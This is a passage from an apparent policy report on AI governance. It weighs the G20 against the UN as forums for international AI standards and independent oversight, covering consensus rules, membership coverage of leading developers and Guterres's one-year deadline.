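The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and conceded that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Early technical work on standards would be useful even if the leaders never agree on a compact.

The G20 has 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, so it is about as large as the group behind the September Call. Yet it includes the home governments of all nine leading developers, while none of the nine is based in the countries named in reports of the Call. Membership therefore matters far more than size. However, the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China can block a text. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising a Politico analysis, lists several obstacles: American reservations, Chinese ambitions,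 pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. It also raises the possibility of a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition would be easier to arrange but would probably have the same gaps in coverage as the Paris Call.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The next UN Dialogue and the Geneva summit both take place before his deadline, which falls in the same month as the G20 leaders' summit. The General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority vote over American objections, as it did when it appointed its scientific panel. But independent overseers would need access to the leading companies' unreleased models, which a General Assembly vote can't give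 them.
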